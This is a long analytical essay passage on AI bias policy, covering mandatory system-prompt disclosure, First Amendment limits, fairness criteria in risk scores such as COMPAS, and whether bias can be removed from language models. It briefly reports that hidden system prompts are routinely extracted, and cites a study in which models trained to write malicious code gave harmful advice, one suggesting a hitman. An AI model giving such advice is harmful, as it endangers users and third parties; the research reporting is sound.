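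Fentonmiller fears that the FTC's approach would endanger such products. He discusses Truthly, a chatbot that openly declares a Catholic outlook and advertises that it "tells you the truth". He thinks users might struggle to reconcile the two claims, and the company could then face charges for producing religious answers. This seems unlikely, because few people who choose a Catholic chatbot would be surprised by Catholic answers. If every slanted chatbot disclosed its slant as plainly as Truthly does, the FTC would have few grounds for complaint. The three groups would accept some compulsory disclosure, provided that companies had to publish only facts, such as the text of a system prompt, and did not have to declare an ideology.

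## The case for mandatory disclosure and user choice

Supporters of mandatory disclosure want the law to require developers to disclose how they steer their models, and to let users choose which model to use. A company could build a chatbot that favours wealth taxes, or one that opposes them, as long as it published the instruction. No official would have to decide which view was right. This avoids the classical liberals' main objection to the FTC's proposal. It would also help the market, since customers can't leave a chatbot over a slant they don't know about. Stephany Kim, a lawyer quoted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, thinks AI companies shouldn't get to choose what everyone else learns about their products.

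The idea suits chatbots much better than hiring software, which applicants don't choose.

### Publishing system prompts

The system prompt is the easiest thing to publish, because the developer has already written it. Publishing it would expose the crudest steering. If the founder of the vegetarian shopping assistant had typed "never recommend meat" into a published prompt, any subscriber could have found the instruction.

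Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, report that most big developers keep their system prompts confidential, and that many models are instructed not to reveal them. Anthropic and xAI are the best-known exceptions. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, reproduce some of xAI's July 2025 edits to the prompt for its Ask Grok feature. On 9 July, xAI deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On 12 July, it added a sentence allowing them again. On 15 July, it told Grok to reach its own conclusions and not to rely on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI. If companies only had to file their prompts once a year, xAI could have made all these changes without telling anyone, so a useful law would require a dated copy of each version.

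Keeping prompts secret doesn't provide much security. Developers can argue that people who know the exact wording of a safeguard may find a way round it. But the studies that Neumann, Sargeant and Singh reviewed report high success rates at extracting hidden prompts, and anyone can download large collections of leaked ones, so secrecy mostly keeps prompts from people who don't look for them.

A bigger problem is that a prompt may not have its intended effect. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about what prompts achieve. Some researchers reduced bias by instructing models to be less biased. Others found that models stopped following instructions in long conversations, or followed low-ranking instructions more reliably than high-ranking ones. Neumann and colleagues warn that regulating the text of prompts may give officials a "false sense of control"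 over how models behave. They criticise the White House's purchasing memo because it lets agencies ask for prompts but doesn't tell them to test what the prompts do.

### Do users want to see them?

Neumann, Pi and Singh asked 109 people whether they wanted some insight into system prompts. Seventy-four said yes, 23 said it depended, and 12 said no. The first two groups make up the 89% that Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation cite as evidence of "strong public support" for this kind of transparency.

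That is too much to conclude from this survey. The participants were paid volunteers from the research site Prolific. They lived in 19 countries, but more than half were in Britain or the United States. All were fluent in English and had used chatbots, and two-thirds had a university degree. Even with a random sample of this size, the margin of error on the 68% who gave a plain yes would be about nine percentage points. Participants also answered the question after spending some time weighing the risks of system prompts, including biased ones. Nobody asked them whether the law should require publication.

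The survey tells us more about what people want from disclosure. About 73% accepted that publishing prompts carries security risks, and 40% accepted that people might use the contents to accuse a company of political bias, yet most still wanted to see the prompts. The full text was the most popular format, but only 27% chose it, compared with 23% for a summary. About 79% wanted some influence over the prompt, though only 8% wanted to edit it freely.

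The company decides what goes into a summary, and a company that is hiding a slant is unlikely to feature it prominently, although a summary would be easier to read.

### Specifications and model cards

A behaviour specification covers more than a prompt does, because developers also train their models to follow it. Two examples, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, are public. The Model Spec sets out a "chain of command" that ranks OpenAI's rules above those of a business using the model, and the business's rules above the user's. Users can learn from this which instructions they cannot change.

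The European Union has a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply with the AI Act. According to Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, the code calls for a specification for the most advanced models, covering the model's principles, how the model should rank them, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt. But the developer gives this document to the model's evaluators, not to the public.

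A specification states only what a company intends, and a company may sincerely tell its chatbot not to favour Democrats and still end up with one that does. But a published rule at least gives critics a standard to apply, which Andrew Bailey lacked when he complained about the ranking of presidents. If one of the companies had published a rule against ranking politicians, he could have shown that its chatbot broke the rule without proving what the right ranking was.

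A model card is a short document that gives basic facts about a model. Most heavily downloaded models already have one, but there is no standard format, and some are much more informative than others. Cards also usually leave out the system prompt. *AI's Political Architecture*, a late 2025 essay from Free Systems, proposes that cards explain when a model stays neutral and when it treats the evidence as settled. The essay cites Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 declined to say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society. If Google had been required to list that question among those on which Gemini stays neutral, somebody would probably have noticed the problem before the public did.

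### Publishing test results

Tests show how a model behaves, even when its documentation describes something different. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of their models' political bias in late 2025, but each company used its own models to grade the answers. A model with a slant may fail to detect it in the answers it grades. Free Systems reports that such grades often differ from Americans' judgments of the same answers.

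The essay's author and two colleagues put contentious questions to the major models available in late summer 2025, showed the answers to a representative sample of Americans, and asked whether each answer was slanted and in which direction. On average, respondents saw a left-wing slant in every major model except Gemini. They rated an answer from Alibaba's Qwen on whether to abolish the death penalty as slanted to the left, one from Amazon's Nova as slanted to the right, and one from Gemini as neutral.

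They rated Grok furthest to the left of the models. This counts against judging a model by its prompt, because xAI's prompt for Ask Grok that summer said it could be politically incorrect. The comparison is loose, though, because the answers in the study may have come from a version of Grok without that prompt.

These ratings measure whether people think an answer is slanted, not whether it is true, and a correct answer can look slanted to someone who dislikes it. Test results also don't show why a model leans one way, and there is not yet a test that a legislature could sensibly require. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation cite a review of AI benchmark papers, which found that nearly all had weaknesses in at least one area and few used statistical testing. For now, the three groups would rather have companies use tests to support claims they already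 make, so a company that advertised its chatbot as even-handed would have to show its evidence.

### Letting users choose a viewpoint

Users can already adjust their chatbots to some extent. ChatGPT accepts custom instructions, and Claude offers a choice of styles. Someone who wants libertarian commentary on the news can ask for it once and have the request apply to later chats. Developers could go further and offer a menu of viewpoints. A user who switched between them would see what the default answer leaves out, probably more clearly than she would from any published document.

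Such settings have less effect than they seem to. They usually add an instruction at the bottom of the chain of command without changing the higher ones, which the user may not be able to see. Several studies in Neumann, Sargeant and Singh's review suggest that models follow built-in values, such as helpfulness, more reliably than values that users specify. Most people also never change a default, so the developer's choice would still matter most.

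Free Systems offers some evidence that people given a menu would not simply choose answers that agree with them. Democrats and Republicans each rated answers slanted their own way more highly than the other side did, but both gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant. However, rating an answer in a survey is different from choosing a chatbot to talk to every day.

The government would have trouble making such a menu compulsory, because it would be forcing companies to produce opinions they reject, much as Florida tried to force newspapers to print replies from politicians.

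### What the government can make a company publish

A law that makes a company publish something regulates its speech, so it has to satisfy the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use. Strict scrutiny is the default when the government tells someone what to say, and laws rarely survive it. Laws regulating commercial speech face an easier test from the *Central Hudson* case, which requires them to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The easiest test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to say so. Under *Zauderer*, the government can require a commercial disclosure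 that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome.

The requirement that compulsory disclosures be "uncontroversial" has become a serious obstacle. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made some pregnancy centres opposed to abortion post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but the Court said abortion was anything but an uncontroversial topic. Courts have since disagreed about how broadly to apply this reasoning. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld a warning about radiation from mobile phones despite some scientific disagreement. Later panels of the same court rejected cancer warnings for two chemicals because scientists disagreed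 about the risk. If scientific disagreement is enough to make a statement controversial, a compulsory label saying that a chatbot "leans left" would have little chance of being upheld.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to the question of bias. California had ordered social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit ruled that X Corp. would probably win its challenge to the law, which the state had called a transparency measure. AEI's *Transparently Unconstitutional* (2024) praises the ruling. The judges applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies address politically charged topics in categories the state had chosen. But they suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies.

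The first big test for AI is another of Musk's lawsuits, in which xAI asked a federal court to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026, and the Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) prints much of his decision. He decided that the law probably regulated commercial speech, because the information helps people choose among models. He accepted that some customers might avoid a model because its data looked politically biased, and thought they had every right to, which is almost exactly the argument for disclosure and user choice.

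California's victory may not last. Bernal used the *Central Hudson* test instead of the *Zauderer* test, which is easier for the state to meet, and wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later in the case. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse him, and that the court had published no decision by 28 November.

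The same court recently allowed California to require companies to publish figures for their own emissions and those from the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked mandatory reports on indirect emissions and on financial risks from climate change, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Before the ruling, FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit's January 9, 2026 Hearing on SB 261* had suggested that the case might separate "compelled data" from "compelled narrative". The ruling fits that distinction only roughly, since indirect emissions are also figures, though companies generally have to estimate them.

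### Publishing a prompt or confessing an ideology

Suppose a company's system prompt includes the sentence "When users ask about gun control, give most weight to public-health research." A law could require the company to post that sentence, and nobody could dispute that it was in the prompt. To use the disclosure route in the FTC's proposal, the company might instead have to tell users that it puts an ideological aim ahead of accuracy. But the company may believe that public-health research is the most accurate evidence, in which case it would have to tell users something it thinks is false.

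Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation think courts might accept a duty to publish the prompt, because the text already exists and publishing it doesn't require the company to take a side. They compare a compulsory statement of ideology to a flag salute or a loyalty oath. They also cite a 2015 case about minerals from war zones, in which an appeals court objected to making a company "publicly condemn itself".

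The distinction is sound, but a document's existence can't be enough to justify making a company publish it. A law that made a newspaper print its instructions to its editorial writers would surely be hard to defend in court. If courts treat a prompt as editorial guidance, as *Moody* gives them some reason to do, they may apply strict scrutiny to a law requiring its disclosure. California's AB 2013 is easier to defend because a list of data sources looks more like a list of ingredients. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts about a product rather than judgements, such as a company's assessment of its own bias. A law requiring only the exact text of the prompt, with dates, would follow that advice.

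### Would disclosure expose the steering?

Few users are likely to read the prompts companies publish. The nine Anthropic prompts in Neumann, Pi and Singh's collection averaged nearly 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, and Neumann and colleagues measured what people said they wanted but didn't test whether they would read it. Publication can still work, because journalists and rival companies have good reasons to read the prompts, and any one of them can tell everyone else what they contain.

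Companies could also write prompts that look harmless. "Rely on reputable sources" can seem unobjectionable to someone who hasn't seen the list of sources, and people disagree about what words such as "fair" and "neutral" mean. A law could require the company to publish any list the prompt refers to, along with instructions from other companies in the chain, but it couldn't do much about vague wording. It would help with lies, because a company that published one prompt and used another would have made a false statement of fact.

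The most serious objection is that developers do much of their steering in training. Training can turn a modest majority view among raters into nearly uniform answers from the model, with no instruction in the prompt. A law that covered only prompts might make things worse, because a company could move any steering it wanted to hide into training, where users are less likely to find it.

AB 2013 deals with a small part of this. Developers must state whether they cleaned or modified their data, and for what purpose. If the founder of the shopping assistant had deleted every mention of chicken from the training data, the company would have had to disclose something about it, though perhaps not much in a "high-level summary". The law doesn't expressly require the company to disclose what it told its raters to prefer. A published specification might include that, and a good test might detect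 the missing chicken whatever the cause. But a company could train its model towards a hidden aim and omit it from every document it published, and discovering that would probably take an audit.

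## Whether all fairness criteria can be met at once

There are several sensible standards of fairness for software that scores people, and a program that meets one usually has to break another. This is a problem for anyone who wants the law to make companies remove bias from hiring, lending or criminal justice software.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The problem became widely known through an argument over COMPAS, a program American courts use to predict reoffending. It scores defendants' risk from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire that covers topics such as past arrests, housing, drug use and friends' criminal behaviour, but not race. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation comparing the scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether police arrested them again within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black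 people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Among those who reoffended, it rated black people low-risk about half as often as white people. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against black defendants.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. ProPublica's own count supports this, since about 60% of both black and white defendants with higher-risk ratings reoffended. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended the program with a slightly different finding, that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

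Both sides had their numbers roughly right but were using different definitions of fairness. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found that a data-processing error had inflated the share of defendants who reoffended from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes how reliable the high-risk ratings look, but has little effect on the gaps ProPublica complained about.

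### Four definitions

A program that flags some people as high-risk sorts everyone into four boxes:

| | Does not reoffend | Reoffends |
|---|---|---|
| **Not flagged** | True negatives (TN) | False negatives (FN) |
| **Flagged** | False positives (FP) | True positives (TP) |

If there are N people in a group, its base rate is p = (TP + FN)/N, the share who reoffend. The main fairness criteria each require some other share to be the same in every group:

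| Criterion | What must be equal | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal selection rates** | The share of the whole group that the program flags | (TP + FP)/N |
| **Equal error rates** | The share of non-reoffenders it flags, and the share of reoffenders it misses | FPR = FP/(FP + TN) and FNR = FN/(FN + TP) |
| **Equal predictive value** | The share of flagged people who reoffend | PPV = TP/(TP + FP) |
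| **Calibration** | The share who reoffend among people with the same score *s* | P(reoffends, given score *s*) |

Each criterion has some merit. Equal selection rates appeal to people who think groups should share a benefit or burden in proportion to their size, and the four-fifths guideline is based on them. A defendant who will stay out of trouble cares most about the false positive rate (FPR), because it is her chance of being wrongly flagged. A judge who reads the scores will want calibration and equal predictive value, so that "high-risk" means the same thing for every defendant.

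Calibration and equal predictive value are similar but not identical. If most flagged people in one group score 9 and most in another score 6, the flag will be correct more often in the first group, even if the scores are calibrated in both.

### Why the definitions conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that equal predictive value and equal error rates are incompatible when base rates differ, apart from some extreme cases. It takes only a little algebra. The number of people the program flags correctly is the number who reoffend times the share it catches, so TP = pN(1 − FNR). For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so FP = pN(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

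FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, every term on the right side of the equation is the same for both groups except p/(1 − p), so their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose a court scores 1,000 younger defendants, half of whom will reoffend, and 1,000 older ones, a fifth of whom will. It can use either of two versions of a program. Both flag 80% of the reoffenders in each age group, but one equalises predictive value across the groups and the other equalises error rates.

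| | Equal predictive value: younger | Equal predictive value: older | Equal error rates: younger | Equal error rates: older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reoffenders** | 500 | 200 | 500 | 200 |
| **Correctly flagged** | 400 | 160 | 400 | 160 |
| **Wrongly flagged** | 100 | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| **PPV** | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| **FPR** | 20% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| **FNR** | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| **Selection rate** | 50% | 20% | 45% | 24% |

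With equal predictive value, a judge can trust a flag equally at any age, but among defendants who would not have reoffended, the younger ones are four times as likely to be flagged as the older ones. Equal error rates remove that gap, but then a third of flagged older defendants would not have reoffended, compared with a ninth of flagged younger ones. A judge who treats all flags alike will therefore be too hard on older defendants. Neither version has equal selection rates.

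This is roughly what happened with COMPAS. In the Broward County data that Chouldechova used, the base rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. Even if predictive values and false negative rates had been equal, these base rates would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than white ones, which widened the gap.

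Northpointe could have closed the gap in false positives only by creating another gap. Chouldechova calculated that closing it while keeping predictive values equal would have made COMPAS miss about 70% of black reoffenders. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let predictive values differ, which a court could do by setting a different cut-off for each race. That would be legally dangerous. In hiring, federal law has banned different pass marks for different races since 1991.

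### The theorem and its exceptions

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give probabilities instead of flags. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group with a score of 0.3, 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who reoffend have the same average score in each group.
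- **Balance for the negative class.** People who don't reoffend have the same average score in each group.

A program can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof starts from calibration, which makes a group's average score equal its base rate, p. Let y be the average score of people who reoffend and x the average score of people who don't. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, that can happen only when y = 1 and x = 0, so the program must give a score of 1 to everyone who reoffends and 0 to everyone else.

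Neither exception helps much. Nobody can predict crime, loan defaults or job performance perfectly. If base rates are equal, a program can satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, but that would be useless, and a more informative program may still break some of them. A program that only gives flags has another option. If it never flags anyone wrongly, its PPV is 1 and its FPR is zero in every group, so it can meet both of Chouldechova's criteria even if it misses some reoffenders. Avoiding every wrong flag is also rarely achievable.

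The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced. A parole board that has never used a computer faces the same conflict, though it may be unaware of it if it has never calculated its error rates. The theorem is therefore not a reason to replace software with people.

### Settling for nearly equal

In practice, few people would insist that two error rates match exactly. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem: the three conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. But the theorem doesn't establish how far prediction could be from perfect, or base rates from equal, under a tolerance of, say, five percentage points.

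In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found that there are often many ways to approximately meet several fairness criteria at once. They searched five real datasets, on subjects such as exam results, loans and diabetes, for lists of people a program could select while keeping false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values close to equal across groups. To avoid assuming a perfect program, they required 30% of each list to be mistakes. Of 32 combinations of an outcome and a way of dividing people into groups, only three had no solution for any length of list.

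Both the level of the base rates and the gap between them mattered. For one outcome in a Ukrainian exam in German, the base rate was 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones, and no list worked. For travel times in an American survey, the gap was slightly wider, with base rates ranging from 49% to 69% between racial groups, but many lists worked because those rates were closer to 50%.

However, the search used the real outcomes. It showed that someone who already knew who would default on a loan could write a fair list with the right number of mistakes in it. A bank doesn't know that in advance, and its information may not be good enough to produce any of those lists. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding a model that produces one is a separate problem. Their result still undermines the common claim that the mathematics makes the attempt hopeless.

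A more accurate program makes it easier to compromise between the criteria. If the company finds better data and cuts the wrong flags to 21 among younger defendants and 17 among older ones, while still catching 80% of reoffenders, the predictive values become about 0.95 and 0.90, and the false positive rates 4.2% and 2.1%. No gap between the groups exceeds five percentage points. But a younger defendant who would not have reoffended is still twice as likely as an older one to be flagged, and ProPublica used the words "twice as likely" to describe its finding about COMPAS. A law that allowed some gap between groups would have to specify whether the limit applies to differences or to ratios.

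How much accuracy is lost by meeting a fairness criterion depends on the criterion. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) cites studies in which developers made error rates more equal with almost no loss of accuracy. Equal selection rates, however, make some error unavoidable when base rates differ. If a program selects the same share *s* of both groups, its error rate in each group must be at least the distance between *s* and that group's base rate, so the two error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates. For the airline with the perfect pilot test, the base rates differed by 18 points, and admitting equal numbers produced errors of 9% in each group, which is exactly this minimum.

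Dai and Xiao argue that each fairness criterion expresses a moral view that some people hold, so developers should keep them all instead of choosing one, and work out how much inconsistency is acceptable. This is good advice for a company writing a report on its software, but it is less useful to a judge when the gaps exceed the acceptable level and the company can shrink one only by widening another.

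### Whether every gap is unfair

The dilemma is smaller if some of the criteria have nothing to do with fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) examines eleven of them and uses a thought experiment with coins to argue that only calibration could be a requirement of fairness.

Suppose everyone in two rooms has a weighted coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads. In room A, 12 people have coins marked 0.75 and 8 have coins marked 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins marked 0.6 and 10 have coins marked 0.4. A program reads each label, reports it as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. If the coins land heads at their labelled rates, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

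This program seems perfectly fair. It ignores which room people are in, and no other method could be expected to predict as well. Yet its false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and its false negative rates are 10% and 40%. Its predictive values are 75% and 60%, and it predicts heads for 60% of room A but 50% of room B. These gaps exist because room B's coins are harder to predict. Hedden concludes that such gaps can't be unfair in themselves. The scores are still calibrated, since a coin marked 0.6 would have the same chance of landing heads in either room.

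The example shows that unequal error rates do not always prove bias, so ProPublica's figures alone could not establish that COMPAS was unfair, though they might still be a reason to suspect it. Hedden accepts that a gap can be evidence of unfairness, and he points out that race, unlike a randomly assigned room, influences how people behave and what can be learned about them from a questionnaire. According to a reply on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website, the criteria he rejects may be necessary for some of today's most widely used decision systems.

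Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that nobody treats a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and sees no good reason to treat algorithms differently. Calibration is also easy to satisfy in objectionable ways. If the court's program gave every younger defendant a score of 0.5 and every older one 0.2, it would be calibrated by age even though it judged people by age alone. Scores that are calibrated for men and women, and for black and white people, may still be miscalibrated for black women.

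Sharad Goel, who studies algorithmic fairness, agrees in the abstract of a talk, *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, that calibration does little to guarantee fair decisions, and warns that requiring equal error rates can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, explain why requiring equal error rates might have this effect with COMPAS. Most violent crime happens within racial groups, so when a court wrongly releases a dangerous white defendant, the victim is likely to be white. COMPAS missed fewer black reoffenders than white ones, so in that respect it protected black people more than white people.

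Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose replacing calibration with a weaker criterion, called Spanning, that can be met alongside equal error rates in nontrivial cases. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, but people who want a score to mean the same thing for everyone may not accept a weaker guarantee.

### Better data and milder consequences

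Some biases involve no conflict between fairness criteria, so the impossibility theorem doesn't justify leaving them uncorrected. Bambauer and Zarsky describe a medical program that used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had received less care than equally sick white patients, partly for financial reasons, so the program underestimated how ill they were. Predicting illness instead of cost could make the program both more accurate and less biased.

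Bad data can also make base rates look different when they are the same. Suppose half the people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, but the police catch 80% of reoffenders in one and 60% in the other. The recorded base rates will be 40% and 30%. Chouldechova raises this worry about her own analysis, citing FBI figures showing that police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Better records would remove the false difference, but there are no records of who committed the unsolved crimes.

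Where the difference is real, a court can still make the errors less harmful. Suppose flagged defendants spend 30 days in jail and the others go free. Under the version of the court's program with equal predictive value, 20% of younger non-reoffenders are flagged and 5% of older ones, so the younger group spends an average of 6 days in jail and the older group 1.5, a gap of 4.5 days. If the court cuts the detention to 10 days, the gap falls to 1.5 days, though the error rates haven't changed. If a flag leads only to an offer of drug treatment, a false positive may do no harm.

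ProPublica treated everyone with a COMPAS score of 5 or more as high-risk, but in a New York study the reoffending rates for those scores ranged from 28.1% to 64.1%. Bambauer and Zarsky similarly suggest that a judge could release people who score up to 4, require bail at 5 or 6 and electronic monitoring at 7 or 8, and detain only those who score 9 or 10. Black defendants might still be overrepresented among those wrongly detained, but far fewer people of any race would be jailed by mistake.

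Hedden compares risk scores to a congestion charge. If the charge is hard on poor drivers, a city could exempt them, but it might do better to keep the charge and cut their taxes. In the same way, a government can leave an accurate score unchanged and address injustice through other policies. He admits that this isn't always possible. A company that sells risk scores controls neither taxes nor what judges do with the scores.

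### The fairness trap

Bambauer and Zarsky argue that lawmakers have set a "fairness trap" for AI developers. Laws and official guidelines call for systems that are accurate, unbiased, private and transparent, but don't establish which aims take priority when they conflict. Critics can then always find some measure on which a system looks bad.

In one of Bambauer and Zarsky's examples, a court has to choose between three risk-scoring tools. The first is fairly accurate but tends to overstate the risk from black and male defendants. The second has no such bias but is slightly less accurate for everybody. The third is accurate and unbiased but needs far more personal data. The court could not settle the choice using any of the official frameworks that Bambauer and Zarsky examined.

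Bambauer and Zarsky also discuss a complaint in the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* about a lender whose software charged graduates of historically black universities more. The evidence came from three fictional applicants who differed in where they had studied, including one from Howard University and one from New York University. They ask whether this would still count as racial bias if Howard's graduates paid the same price as graduates of the University of Idaho, a mostly white university whose students have similar prospects. The Blueprint doesn't specify whether a lender should offer equal prices to different groups or make sure that people who pay the same price default equally often.

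The criticism fits the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers to look for and reduce bias but doesn't name a fairness criterion. It fits American employment law less well, because disparate-impact law sets an order of priority, in which employers can justify a gap in selection rates if the test that produces it is job-related. Colorado's 2024 act seems to have borrowed this order.

Until legislators choose, Bambauer and Zarsky would accept almost any trade-off that a developer has made deliberately and carefully, provided that the system has no needless flaws, meaning flaws the developer could fix without making the system significantly worse in some other way. This would protect careful developers from impossible demands. But it would also let a company choose whichever criterion suits its customers and write down a respectable reason, while the people it scores would have no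 say. The ban on needless flaws is more demanding than it sounds, because a company has to test its software to find them, and it resembles the duty that civil rights groups want.

### What a law that chose would look like

A law that picked a criterion would be more technical than a general ban on bias. For risk scores used before trial, it might read: "A court may use a program only if the share of flagged defendants whom the police arrest for a violent crime within two years differs by no more than five percentage points between racial groups. The vendor must publish the program's error rates for each group but need not equalise them." If this rule also applied to age groups, the version of the court's program with equal predictive value would pass and the version with equal error rates would fail. A law that required similar error rates instead would reverse the result.

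The legislature would also have to allow for chance variation. Suppose the program flags 500 younger and 200 older defendants, and its true predictive value is 0.8 for both groups. The measured values would still differ by more than the five-point tolerance about one time in seven. The law would need to require larger samples or a statistical test, and small courts might have to pool their records.

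The right criterion probably depends on what happens to the people the program selects. Equal predictive value makes sense for a judge comparing defendants. If a school uses a program to offer extra tutoring, the worst mistake is to overlook a pupil who needs it, so the law might require equal false negative rates. If a shop uses face recognition to look for thieves, as Rite Aid did, a false positive can mean that a guard confronts an innocent customer, which is a good reason to put false positive rates first.

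Choosing a criterion would also make it obvious who loses. In the court's case, if a legislature required equal predictive value instead of equal error rates, 50 more younger defendants and 40 fewer older ones would be wrongly flagged. Bambauer and Zarsky expect lawmakers to keep avoiding such decisions, because whatever they decide, someone with a real example of unfairness will complain.

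## Whether bias can be removed from a language model

A legislature can choose a fairness criterion for a program that only scores defendants, but a language model does thousands of different jobs, from grading loan applications to telling jokes about Sicilians. Some researchers argue that no such model can be free of bias, while developers publish tests in which bias has fallen sharply. Both could be right, because a developer may be able to remove most of one bias from one kind of answer but not every bias from every kind.

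Lawmakers can't reasonably require a language model to be free of bias if that is impossible. If it is merely hard, they can set a limit on bias and tighten it as methods improve.

### What a model learns about nurses

*Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) argues that harmful bias is inevitable in language models as developers now build them. The argument uses three statistical facts about American nurses: they work in healthcare, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress on a formal occasion. The first fact is part of what "nurse" means. The second only happens to be true, but nobody minds if a person or a program uses it to guess who is a nurse. The third also only happens to be true, but a party guest who met a man in a suit and a woman in a dress, and guessed that she was the nurse, would be rude, even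 though the statistics favour that guess.

In pre-training text, "nurse" often appears near "hospital" because of what the word means, and near "she" because most nurses have been women. Learning both patterns improves the model's predictions, and the training objective does not distinguish between them.

Resnik also suggests a mathematical definition of harmful bias. P(o) is the probability that a model gives output *o* when it uses everything in a prompt, and Q(o) is the probability when it can't use information it ought to ignore, such as an applicant's race. The distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ P(o) ln[P(o)/Q(o)], which is zero if that information makes no difference. Suppose a model recommends an applicant 60% of the time when it knows his race and 50% of the time when it doesn't. Then D = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02. (Resnik's formula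 uses the inverse of D, which seems to be a slip, because it would make the bias infinite when race made no difference.) To eliminate racial bias, a developer would have to get D to zero for every prompt. Deleting the word "black" from an application wouldn't achieve that, because names, schools and dialect also reveal race.

Post-training can reduce harmful bias, but Resnik doubts that it can eliminate it. Raters have their own biases, and there are far fewer raters than people who wrote the training text. Norms also change, sometimes faster than companies release models. Finally, post-training includes a penalty for changing the model too much, which keeps it from producing gibberish that happens to score well. That penalty protects everything the model has learned, including stereotypes.

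He compares trying to remove bias to squeezing a balloon, which bulges somewhere else. In one study he cites, models described African Americans in flattering terms when asked directly, but still showed prejudice against people who wrote in African-American dialect. In another, researchers trained models to write malicious code and found that they also gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects, with one suggesting that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman.

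This is a good argument that pre-training won't remove bias by itself, and that nobody can currently guarantee that post-training has removed it. But it isn't a proof like the impossibility theorem for risk scores. People write about stereotypes as well as repeating them, so a model can learn from the same text that it is rude to assume a woman is a nurse. Resnik accepts that a model can describe this distinction and give unbiased answers, but he thinks the stereotype may still be in the model. He also limits his claim to current designs. A system that stored a word's settled meaning separately from its associations might do better, though he doesn't propose one in detail.

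### Fairness without a fixed task

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis and colleagues (2024) argue that each technical definition of fairness either makes no sense for a general-purpose model or is infeasible to meet, because there are too many combinations of populations, uses and personal characteristics.

To compare a language model's false positive rates across groups, a developer needs a yes-or-no prediction about each person, the actual outcome and the person's group. A request for a bedtime story provides none of these. A hiring task may provide all three, but a model that is fair to job applicants may still be unfair to borrowers, so the developer would have to test each use separately. Combining two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands gives 40 groups, so testing 1,000 uses would require estimating 40,000 false positive rates, each from hundreds of cases.

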